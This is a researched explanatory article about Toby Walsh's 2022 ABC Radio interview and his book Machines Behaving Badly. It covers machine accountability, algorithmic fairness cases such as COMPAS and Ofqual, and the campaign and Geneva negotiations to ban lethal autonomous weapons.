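# Toby Walsh on ABC Radio's Conversations: Machine Ethics, Autonomous Weapons and Superintelligence

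## Which episode is this, and what is known about it?

*Artificial Intelligence — a moral future* is a radio interview with Toby Walsh, professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) released it on 6 June 2022 as an episode of *Conversations*, its weekday interview programme. It runs for 47 minutes and 9 seconds. The Melbourne publisher Black Inc had just released Walsh's book *Machines Behaving Badly: The Morality of AI*, and the ABC pointed listeners to it in the episode notes.

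The episode is reliably dated to 6 June 2022. Walsh's public diary of media appearances, on his site *Toby Walsh*, lists "ABC RN, Conversations with Richard Fidler" for that day (RN is Radio National, the ABC's national talk network). Podcast directories are less reliable for dates because they convert release times between time zones and can show an episode a day early or late. 6 June was a Monday, and the neighbouring episodes in the ABC's list for *Conversations* also fall on weekdays.

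Richard Fidler very probably conducted this interview. He and Sarah Kanowski share the presenting, and the ABC credits both in the episode notes but does not say which of them spoke to Walsh. The diary entry points to Fidler, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programme was called *Conversations with Richard Fidler* until 2018 and Walsh may have kept using the old name. The day of the week is better evidence, since Fidler usually presents from Monday to Wednesday and Kanowski on Thursday and Friday.

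*Conversations* has been on air since 2006 and gives most of each episode to one guest. *Conversations with Richard Fidler*, an entry in the AustLit database of Australian writing, quotes the programme's summary of its format as "an hour spent in the life of someone else". The guests are varied, and the audience is general. The episodes on either side of Walsh's were called "Putting lipstick on a great white shark" and "Michelle versus the Atlantic Ocean".

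Walsh has been on *Conversations* at least twice, so the title is the safest way to identify the 2022 interview. The ABC released the other episode, "Toby Walsh: the power and perils of Chat GPT", on 31 July 2023. The interview could also be confused with Walsh's August 2018 appearance on *The Conversation Hour*, a separate programme on ABC Radio Melbourne, when he was promoting an earlier book, *2062: The World that AI Made*. His diary has no *Conversations* entry for 2018, or for 2026 up to early August, so it shows no sign of an interview tied to his most recent book, *God AI*. The diary includes even regional breakfast shows, so it would be odd for it to omit an interview of this length.

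### What the description covers

In its description of the episode, which is about 120 words long, the ABC says that Walsh asks whether people can teach machines fairness and how to stop lethal autonomous weapons from spreading. It also says that AI helps people navigate and communicate, that it underlies accurate medical technology, and that companies or campaigns can use it to influence what people buy and how they vote. The ABC's topic tags for the episode include robotics, Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) and Google.

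Artificial intelligence, or AI, is intelligence shown by machines rather than by people or animals. Because intelligence is hard to define, researchers often define AI by behaviour instead. The podcaster Stilgherrian gave one common version in *The 9pm Killer Robot Restaurant Booking with UNSW Scientia Professor Toby Walsh* in September 2022: AI research studies systems that perceive their surroundings and act so as to have the best chance of reaching their goals. Route planners, programs that look for tumours in scans and programs that decide which advertisement a person sees all fit that definition, and each does one kind of job.

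The question about fairness belongs to the field of algorithmic fairness. Researchers there study what it means for an automated decision to treat groups of people fairly, and how to achieve it. The decision might be who gets a loan or whose job application a recruiter reads.

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. States have not agreed on a single definition, and where the boundary lies matters a lot in negotiations. The definition here includes a drone that a soldier launches into an area and that then picks out and attacks a vehicle, but excludes one whose pilot watches a video feed and decides on each strike, however much software it carries. Walsh has campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2015.

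The ABC's description does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people across most intellectual tasks. Both differ from the systems the ABC lists in breadth as well as skill. A chess program that can beat every human player but is useless at drafting a letter is neither. Walsh had written about the prospect of these broader systems in *2062*, published four years before the interview.

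### How much the description can prove

The programme description is an advertisement. It is good evidence that the producers thought fairness and weapons worth advertising, and it would be surprising if the interview left either out. It is much weaker evidence of what Walsh said about them. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, 47 minutes of talk is some 7,000 words, and the description is less than a fiftieth of that length. The wording is also the ABC's. A producer wrote that AI "is also responsible for lethal autonomous weapons", and Walsh may or may not put it that way.

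There is also reason for caution about the ABC's description, because much of its wording seems to come from publicity for the book. ANU's *In conversation with Toby Walsh*, a notice for an author event at the Australian National University in May 2022, contains a very similar passage. Both call AI an essential part of our lives and then describe its power over shopping and voting in nearly the same words, although the university's notice also mentions who gets shortlisted for a job. Both also mention medicine. The most likely explanation is that each organisation worked from material supplied with the book. If so, somebody could have written most of the ABC's description before the interview.

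The description doesn't mention superintelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the episode didn't cover it. The presenter had three-quarters of an hour to fill, and Walsh had written a book about machines overtaking people, so the subject could easily have come up. The description also contains no biography, not even where Walsh grew up, although *Conversations* is a programme about people's lives. Either this was an unusual episode or the description leaves out a good part of it.

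The ABC does not appear to have published a transcript. The book and Walsh's other talks from the same weeks are better sources for his opinions from this period. Andrew Leigh, a federal politician and former economics professor, spoke with Walsh at the university on 10 May, and on his podcast, *Andrew Leigh MP*, he lists the questions behind that conversation. They include whether Alexa is racist, whether robots can have rights, what happens if a self-driving car kills someone, and what limits to put on facial recognition. Fidler, if he was the interviewer, was working from the same book less than four weeks later, so it is reasonable to guess that some of these questions came up again, particularly given the Alexa tag.

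### Walsh's research and books

Walsh is originally from Britain. He studied theoretical physics and mathematics at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh under Alan Bundy, a specialist in automated reasoning. In Australia he was scientific director of NICTA, then the national research centre for information technology, and he is now Chief Scientist of UNSW's AI institute. In 2018 he chaired the expert group that prepared a report on AI for Australia's Chief Scientist. His standing among researchers, however, comes from his work on three more technical subjects. He says Google Scholar ranks him first in the world in all three.

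One is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For example, a host who wants to invite either Ann or Ben, but not both, can invite Ben if Ann is away. If Ben is away too, no guest list meets the conditions. Real problems of this form, such as checking the design of a computer chip, involve enormous numbers of true-or-false choices. Thirty choices allow more than a billion combinations, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Researchers look for methods that reach an answer without trying them all.

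Constraint programming extends the idea to choices with more than two options. A university timetable is a typical case. The user states what needs deciding (a room and an hour for each class) and the rules (no lecturer in two places at once, no class too big for its room). The program tries an assignment, rules out the options it makes impossible, and goes back to change an earlier choice when no valid options remain.

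Computational social choice is the closest of the three to the ethical questions in the interview. It studies how to combine many people's wishes or claims into one decision, as in an election or the division of scarce goods, and how hard the result is to compute. Walsh's recent work includes organ matching, which means deciding which patient should receive a donated organ. Anyone who designs such a system has to write down a rule for which patients get priority and defend it to those who have to wait.

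Walsh's background affects how much weight to give his views on each subject. His views on fair allocation draw on his own research. On weapons, he is a computer scientist who has spent years in the diplomatic debate and openly advocates for one side. He is a well-informed observer of the prospects for superintelligence, but his technical reputation comes mostly from methods that use explicit rules, while the advances behind ChatGPT came from neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. His technical record therefore supports his forecasts about superintelligence less than it supports his views on fairness, though this doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

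His books for general readers, in order, are these:

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *It's Alive!: Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots* | The history of AI and its state at the time |
| 2018 | *2062: The World that AI Made* | How AI may change society by the middle of the century |
| 2022 | *Machines Behaving Badly: The Morality of AI* | The ethical problems AI raises |
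| 2023 | *Faking It: Artificial Intelligence in a Human World* | The ways AI imitates human abilities |
| 2025 | *The Shortest History of AI* | A brief history of the field |
| 2026 | *God AI* | The prospect of superintelligence |

Some bibliographies of Walsh list more books than this. The computing faculty at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, includes *Machines That Think* in its profile of him, but that is the American title of *It's Alive!*. Wilson da Silva (2022), announcing a June talk with Walsh in *Inner West Council Libraries presents Speaker Series*, said Walsh had written three books for a general audience, which was correct at the time.

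### The interview in the year 2022

Walsh had been talking about *Machines Behaving Badly* for more than a month before he appeared on *Conversations*. On 2 May the think tank Per Capita released an episode about the book on its technology podcast, *Burning Platforms* (2022). Walsh's diary then lists a launch at a Melbourne bookshop on 3 May, a conversation in Sydney with the ethicist Simon Longstaff on 5 May, the Canberra event with Leigh on 10 May, and further launches in the last week of the month. On 1 June he spoke with Paul Barclay on *Big Ideas*, another long-form Radio National programme. Three days after the *Conversations* episode he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, also titled "Machines Behaving Badly", and in September and October he gave keynotes with the same title in Cologne, Copenhagen and Amsterdam.

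An author on such a tour tends to repeat the same examples, which is another reason to think the radio interview resembled the other talks. The interview was released on 6 June, but Walsh could have recorded it days or weeks earlier.

The episode came almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most listeners knew AI through the uses in the ABC's description, such as directions on a phone, a voice assistant in the kitchen, and software that chose which advertisements and political messages they saw. Few had held a long conversation with a machine. But on 13 June, a week after the episode, Walsh was back on Radio National to discuss Google's rejection of claims that one of its chatbots had become sentient.

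Walsh's diary has four entries for January 2022 and twenty-four for January 2023. The later entries include a Guardian podcast on ChatGPT and a radio interview about universities setting more pen-and-paper tests because of AI. The increase is a rough measure of how much ChatGPT raised demand for people who could explain AI. The *Conversations* interview dates from the quieter period before ChatGPT, when a broadcaster could introduce AI to a general audience by starting with whether machines can be fair.

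## Can machines be made fair or moral?

In *Machines Behaving Badly*, Walsh (2022) argues that people can make machines fairer but not moral, and so should limit what they let machines decide. The early chapters describe the people and companies behind AI. Later ones cover autonomy, ethical rules, fairness, privacy and the climate, and the last of the ten discusses what to do. Walsh doubts that many of the fairness problems have simple fixes, and offers a dozen lessons instead.

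### Why Walsh thinks machines cannot be moral

Walsh's argument is mainly about accountability. In his Vienna lecture, he said that a smartphone feels no pain and nobody can punish it, so it can hardly answer for what it does (Aichinger-Fankhauser, 2022, *Why We Rely on Badly Behaving Machines*). His book makes the same case. Aloni's critical review, *Moral machines*, quotes his view that machines are "made of the wrong stuff to be moral beings".

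Walsh set out his argument most clearly in 2023, in a public conversation with the journalist Kerry O'Brien that appears in Griffith University's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence*. He said that law and morality need a conscious being to hold accountable, and that a machine acting on its own is not conscious, so there may be nobody to blame when it does harm. He calls this an "accountability gap" and thinks it is the only really new philosophical problem that AI raises. He would give machines autonomy only in limited circumstances, where it is clear which people will answer for them.

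Walsh is more certain about present machines than future ones. Klikauer's (2023) favourable review, *Toby Walsh. Machines Behaving Badly*, quotes him as saying that we cannot build moral machines today. AI and Faith's *A Review of Toby Walsh's Machines Behaving Badly* quotes him as only suspecting that they will never be possible. Klikauer also quotes him as saying that we may have obligations to machines if they ever become conscious, and might then have to ask whether we can switch them off.

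The weakest step is from a machine's inability to feel pain to the conclusion that it can't be held responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could deserve blame for a war crime even though they could not feel pain. Whether that would be a reason to punish them depends on what punishment is for. Punishment could not make a robot suffer, but it might change how that robot and others behave.

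Companies raise a similar difficulty. They feel nothing either, yet courts fine them, and Walsh told O'Brien that fines set as a share of a technology company's worldwide turnover get its attention. He also called corporations human institutions, which suggests the reply that a fine on a company reaches the people who own and run it. If so, whether a penalty would reach a person behind the machine matters more than whether the machine can suffer. Walsh's practical advice would then be sound even if his claim about pain were wrong.

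### How a system picks up bias

A machine-learning system finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. If the records are skewed, its decisions will be too, even if nobody intended it.

One of Walsh's main examples is predictive policing, which uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The records include only crime that people reported or police found. Suppose two suburbs have the same amount of crime, but police send twenty patrols to one and ten to the other. If every patrol records ten offences, the first suburb shows 200 and the second 100. A program that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep the ratio at two to one indefinitely, and the new data will seem to confirm that the split is right. If police instead send ten extra patrols to whichever suburb looks worse, the next count is 300 to 100. Walsh warns that predictive policing can both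 repeat past bias and magnify it through a feedback loop.

His other main example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped students from sitting their exams. Teachers predicted grades, and the algorithm adjusted them so that each class's results resembled those of the previous three years at the same school. It lowered about four in ten grades. Most classes of fewer than 15 students kept their teachers' predictions, because there was too little data to adjust them. Private school students benefited because small classes are more common at their schools, which also tended to have better past results. After street protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

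Ofqual had checked for bias by confirming that the shares of grades going to groups defined by gender, ethnicity and income matched those of recent years. A system can therefore pass several sensible tests of fairness and still treat a strong student at a weak school badly. Walsh thinks the algorithm worked as its designers intended, but that they had not thought hard enough about what the public would accept as fair.

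Walsh says that removing race or gender from the data is a possible first step, but that eliminating bias is harder than that. Other facts carry much of the same information. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not use race, but *AI in the dock* points out that it does use poverty and living in a high-crime neighbourhood, both of which are likely to correlate with race. One of the tool's developers has said that leaving out such features makes COMPAS less accurate.

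### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the risk-assessment tool COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct about the numbers, but they disagreed about which numbers measure fairness.

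Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two standards conflict. Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires that among people labelled high risk, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires both groups to have the same false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders labelled low risk).

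The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend. In each group, the score labels 60% of reoffenders high-risk, and 75% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
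| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there. A quarter of those flags are wrong, and these errors are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

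The general relation, with *p* for the share of a group that reoffends and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk labels that are right, is:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the score's high-risk label is never wrong or is never given to a reoffender.

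A designer can equalise the false-positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If the designer lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept the label right 75% of the time, the score would identify only 15% of group A's reoffenders and miss 425 of them rather than 200. If the designer instead let group B's rate rise to 20%, 160 people in group B would be wrongly labelled, and the label would be right only 43% of the time in that group, compared with 75% in group A.

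In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If all else were equal, the formula would give a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders (28%) than of white ones (47.7%), according to *AI in the dock*, which widens the gap.

At about the same time, Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova summarises, proved a related theorem about whole scales of scores rather than a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) presented the argument to newspaper readers in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, and said the case against COMPAS was less clear than it looked.

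Walsh's book uses COMPAS as a case study of false positives among racial minorities, according to Korpela (2022) in the law journal review *Toby Walsh (2022) Machines Behaving Badly*. Klikauer quotes Walsh's count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness in use among machine-learning researchers. Neither reviewer mentions the proof that some of these definitions conflict, so it is uncertain whether Walsh discusses it.

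The theorem shows that unequal false-positive rates are not, by themselves, evidence of a badly built score. It does not show that COMPAS is fair, because people wrongly labelled high-risk can still be harmed. Chouldechova shows that if the label brings a longer sentence, people in one group who would not have reoffended serve more time on average than their counterparts in the other. The extra time equals the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the time the label adds. In the example above, if the label adds a year, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about 55 days more on average than their counterparts in group B. If the label instead brings help, such as closer support after release, the same gap may benefit group A.

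The reoffending rates may also be wrong. They come from official records, so Walsh's point about patrols applies to them too. If police watch one group more closely, they will catch more of its reoffenders, and its recorded rate will be higher even if the two groups behave alike.

### Are people any fairer?

The strongest objection to Walsh's caution is that the alternative to a biased machine is usually a biased person, a premise he accepts. He opens his chapter on fairness with the advantages of automated decisions, which are consistent, could be more transparent than human ones, and produce data that lets us check for the first time whether our decisions are fair. In defence of Ofqual, he notes that in a normal year only 45% of Scottish students get the grade their teachers estimate.

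Walsh still wants to hold machines to a higher standard than people. According to Aloni, his two reasons are that machines are unlikely ever to be accountable for their mistakes and that we can demand more of them, both legally and technically. The second reason is better, because changing one program and testing it again before anybody uses it is easier than retraining every judge in a country.

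At *Who's Afraid of AI?*, a UNSW Centre for Ideas panel in May 2023, the journalist Tracey Spicer raised the case of an algorithm that gives a hospital's last ventilator to a 30-year-old rather than a 55-year-old. Walsh replied that doctors already make such choices informally, and that writing them into code forces a society to state its priorities openly. Spicer, citing an expert she had interviewed, added that algorithms leave something like a paper trail, which might make discrimination easier to prove.

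Both points have some force, and the COMPAS dispute supports them, because nobody could have compared error rates so precisely if judges had relied on instinct alone. But measuring a bias does not settle which definition of fairness to use, and it does not make anyone correct the bias. In another talk that month, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Toby Walsh on the Artificial in Artificial Intelligence*, he described asking an image generator for a chief executive on the phone and getting only men. He said developers had known about the problem for years and had simple ways to fix it, but had not bothered.

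### Cars, faces and written rules

Walsh favours self-driving cars even though he opposes autonomous weapons. In Griffith University's transcript, he says that about 1,000 Australians die on the roads each year, almost all because of human error, and that autonomous cars will bring the number close to zero within 20 or 30 years. That forecast is bold, but it explains why he views the two technologies differently.

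Walsh dismisses the idea of deciding a car's ethics by vote. MIT's Moral Machine website asks visitors whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. In passages that Klikauer quotes, Walsh objects that people often say one thing and do another, and that the site's users are not a balanced sample of the population.

Korpela quotes Walsh as saying that facial recognition software may one day be less biased than people. Less bias would not remove his other worry, which is surveillance. A system that recognises everybody equally well is fairer in one sense, but it is also more useful to an authoritarian state. Walsh told O'Brien that computers are the perfect tool for such a state because they can watch a whole population, and he gave China as his example.

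The best-known written rules for machines are science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break the first two laws. According to Korpela, Walsh finds these laws too simple for real ethical choices. For example, the first law gives no guidance to a car that will injure somebody whichever way it turns.

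### What he proposes, and what reviewers made of it

Walsh's first remedy is to hand fewer decisions to machines, especially high-stakes ones, if we can't make the machines moral. Korpela lists his other remedies as explainable, auditable systems, tighter regulation, and public education. On the 2023 panel, Walsh added that much of the necessary law already exists, including product liability and privacy law. Aloni reports that Walsh also sees promise in AI that runs on a person's own device and keeps their data there.

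Most reviewers liked the book. IET, the engineering institution, praised its insider's account of the small community that builds AI, and Korpela found the remedies convincing. Aloni was much less satisfied, and complained that Walsh compares lists of principles without first saying what a moral person or society would look like. Aloni also thought that Walsh underrates power, and asked who would build private devices when technology companies make their money from shared data. Walsh explains in detail, and mostly persuasively, how unfair systems arise, but this second criticism is fair because several of his remedies depend on companies acting against their commercial interests, or on governments making them do so.

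## Why does Walsh want autonomous weapons banned, and has the campaign worked?

Walsh wants a ban because he thinks autonomous weapons would make killing cheap, fast and hard to hold anyone responsible for. His case does not depend on superintelligence, since a drone that can recognise a person and steer towards them is dangerous enough. More than eleven years after his first open letter, no ban exists. In November 2026 states agreed to start drafting international rules, but not that the rules would be binding or would prohibit anything.

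### The letters, the boycott and the Russian ban

Walsh helped to organise the 2015 letter with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. They released it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 researchers and other experts had signed by then, and more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" allowed for defensive systems, such as the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The letter also excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

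Meaningful human control requires that a person decides each use of force and understands it well enough to answer for it. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. The Pentagon prefers a looser standard. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target.

In August 2017, at the same conference series in Melbourne, Walsh released a letter from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They addressed it to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The founders implored these states to find a way to protect people from the weapons. They did not demand a ban, although newspapers reported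 that they had. The letter carried some extra weight because the signatories ran the kind of companies that could have profited from such weapons.

The boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, was more confrontational. In February 2018 KAIST opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and a Korean newspaper linked the centre to autonomous weapons. On 4 April more than 50 researchers, organised by Walsh, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president ruled out developing autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, publicly gave that assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April. The assurance did not close the centre or provide for inspections.

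The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations now called Stop Killer Robots, started in 2013, before Walsh began campaigning. He has worked alongside it and has spoken to diplomats at the UN in New York and Geneva. He gave the campaign technical authority, because governments find it harder to dismiss a warning about AI when it comes from AI researchers.

Russia barred Walsh from entry indefinitely in 2022, after he publicly criticised its use of AI in war. It blacklisted hundreds of other Australians that year as Australia imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, so it is unclear how much his work on weapons influenced the decision.

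### How autonomous are today's weapons?

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remotely operated weapons, which a pilot steers all the way to the target. If the other side jams the radio link, the pilot loses control, often in the last few hundred metres.

Jamming has pushed both armies towards partial autonomy. In one common arrangement, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software then tracks it and flies the final stretch. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still picks the target, so these drones fall outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. But armies want more autonomy because of this higher success rate, and letting the drones pick their own targets would mostly require changes to software.

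Some weapons already attack targets that no person has individually approved. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. But a radar emits a recognisable signal, so identifying one is far easier than telling a fighter from a farmer.

Evidence that autonomous weapons have hunted people is weaker. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had pursued retreating fighters there in 2020, and it called the Turkish-made Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone. The drone's manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to authorise an attack. In 2023 the developers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that it had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale, but they had a commercial interest in promoting it. Outsiders can rarely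 settle such disputes, because video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

A person can also be involved without having much control. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts make independent checks. Lavender doesn't fire anything, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but 20 seconds would hardly count as meaningful human control. More broadly, militaries increasingly use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight, according to the introduction to Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026).

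In September 2026 the expert group that discusses these weapons under the CCW agreed to describe them as any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this leaves important questions open. The description depends on what a system can do, so a sensor or data-processing program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and a drone with an autonomous mode might count even if its owner never switches that mode on. The description is also not yet a legally binding definition.

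### Who answers for a killing?

Walsh's view that nobody can hold a machine to account matters most when the machine is a weapon. A soldier who shoots a man trying to surrender can go to prison, but if a drone fails to recognise the surrender and kills him, a court might have nobody to convict. The programmer did not intend the death, and the commander may not have foreseen it. Sparrow set out this argument in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, eight years before Walsh's first letter.

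Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, disagrees. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), he and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that a person still decides how to program the weapon and when to use it. A commander who releases it in a crowded town, knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, commits a crime just as they would with any other weapon.

That answer covers reckless commanders, but not a careful commander whose well-tested weapon makes a freak mistake. The same is true of a guided missile that goes astray, though, and nobody thinks this alone is a reason to ban missiles. It is fair for Walsh to worry that autonomy could make such cases much more common. States could also hold commanders liable for every mistake their weapons make, but it's unresolved whether that would be just, or whether any commander would accept the weapons on those terms.

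Other opponents of these weapons object to them even if somebody can be blamed for what they do. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called them "morally repugnant" in July 2026 and argued that only people should make decisions over life and death (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). This objection would apply however much the technology improved, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed.

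### Could machines follow the laws of war better than soldiers?

International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test known as proportionality. Walsh argues that machines cannot reliably make either judgment. A person carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a shepherd or a soldier who is surrendering. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it means weighing lives against the value of a target, which can change within minutes.

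Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known case on the other side. He argues that a robot can wait until it is sure before it fires, because it need not protect itself, and that it will not kill out of fear or revenge. He points to a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any that break them. He favours a moratorium while researchers find out whether this can work. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, went further in 2021, calling it a moral imperative at least to pursue the idea that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes.

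Walsh replied to arguments of this kind in *Why the United Nations Must Move Forward With a Killer Robots Ban*, a 2016 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a robot that behaves ethically, and that somebody could hack one even if it existed. The second point is more durable, because the first gets weaker as machines improve, and machine vision has improved enormously since 2016. However capable the machines become, a government that wanted to kill civilians could leave out Arkin's governor.

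Arkin's proposal also supports autonomy less than it seems to. If a program can spot an unlawful attack, an army could use it to stop a human operator from firing and still require a person to approve every strike. That would provide much of the protection without handing the decision to a machine. No public combat data is good enough to show whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

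Some governments say existing law is sufficient whether or not autonomous weapons can obey it. The British Foreign Office took that position in 2015, arguing that humanitarian law already regulated these weapons. On this view, using a machine that can't obey the law is already illegal, and there is no legal reason to ban one that can. Walsh's comparison with chemical weapons suggests why a ban might still be useful. Indiscriminate attacks would be unlawful even without a treaty on poison gas, but states still wanted a specific ban, partly because a plain rule is easier to police than a judgment about each attack.

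### Scale and spread

Walsh describes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because a handful of people could use them to launch a huge attack. If each attack drone needs a pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots, and somebody has to recruit them, train them and persuade them to kill. Autonomous drones would remove that requirement. This argument holds even if the machines make no mistakes. A dictator who doubts that his soldiers would fire on a crowd would have particular reason to want such weapons.

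The 2015 letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would spread and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and reach the black market once large armies mass-produced them.

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, used the weapons' low cost to argue against the letter in *IEEE Spectrum* that same summer. If anyone can build an armed robot from commercial parts, he argued, no treaty will prevent it. Walsh replied with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They were mainly concerned that weapons would be supplied in such large numbers that one person could kill thousands anonymously. A terrorist in a workshop might make ten armed drones, whereas an arms factory can make a hundred thousand. A ban aimed at factories could therefore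 make a great difference even if it didn't stop people from building drones in workshops.

Walsh makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but the war in Ukraine has made his position harder to put into practice. Small drones are now mass-produced, and a ban would have to cover their software as well as the factories that make them.

He also rejects the hope that robots will fight only other robots and spare people. He points out that wars are mostly not fought on empty plains, and that the robots would be fighting in towns where people live.

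### Would a ban hold?

Walsh does not expect perfect compliance with a ban. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons long after the 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed their use in war. But most states have destroyed their stocks, arms companies do not advertise nerve gas, and governments that use it face diplomatic consequences. His favourite precedent is the CCW's own 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Lasers are widely used, including in eye surgery, but Walsh noted in his 2016 essay that blinding lasers were absent from Syria's battlefields. He thinks a ban on autonomous weapons could work the same way, by creating a stigma and cutting off open sales.

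Verifying a ban is the hardest practical problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their code, and an army can change the code after the inspectors leave. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, opposed a global ban in its 2021 report partly for this reason. It also expected Russia and China to break any promise they made, in which case a ban would restrain only the states that complied.

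Walsh can answer that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. But the 1972 convention against biological weapons also lacks an inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, writes that bans are more likely to succeed when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value, and when only a few countries have to cooperate. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had little need of them, but armies highly value autonomy because it lets a drone keep working through jamming. Even an established ban can weaken when states feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

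These comparisons support a modest version of Walsh's claim, that a treaty could plausibly keep autonomous weapons that target people off the open market and make their use shameful. A treaty is much less likely to make a major power give up autonomous weapons during a war it might lose. Walsh has said that he expects an eventual ban, but fears that governments will act only after seeing the weapons misused.

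### What Geneva decided in November 2026

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so in practice any state can veto a decision. In 2023 they asked their expert group to draw up elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. This wording meant the group could work on a text without deciding whether it would become a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

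By then a treaty had wide support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number was over 70. According to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of them were members of the CCW. That is barely half of its 128 members, and the rest include the states whose weapons matter most.

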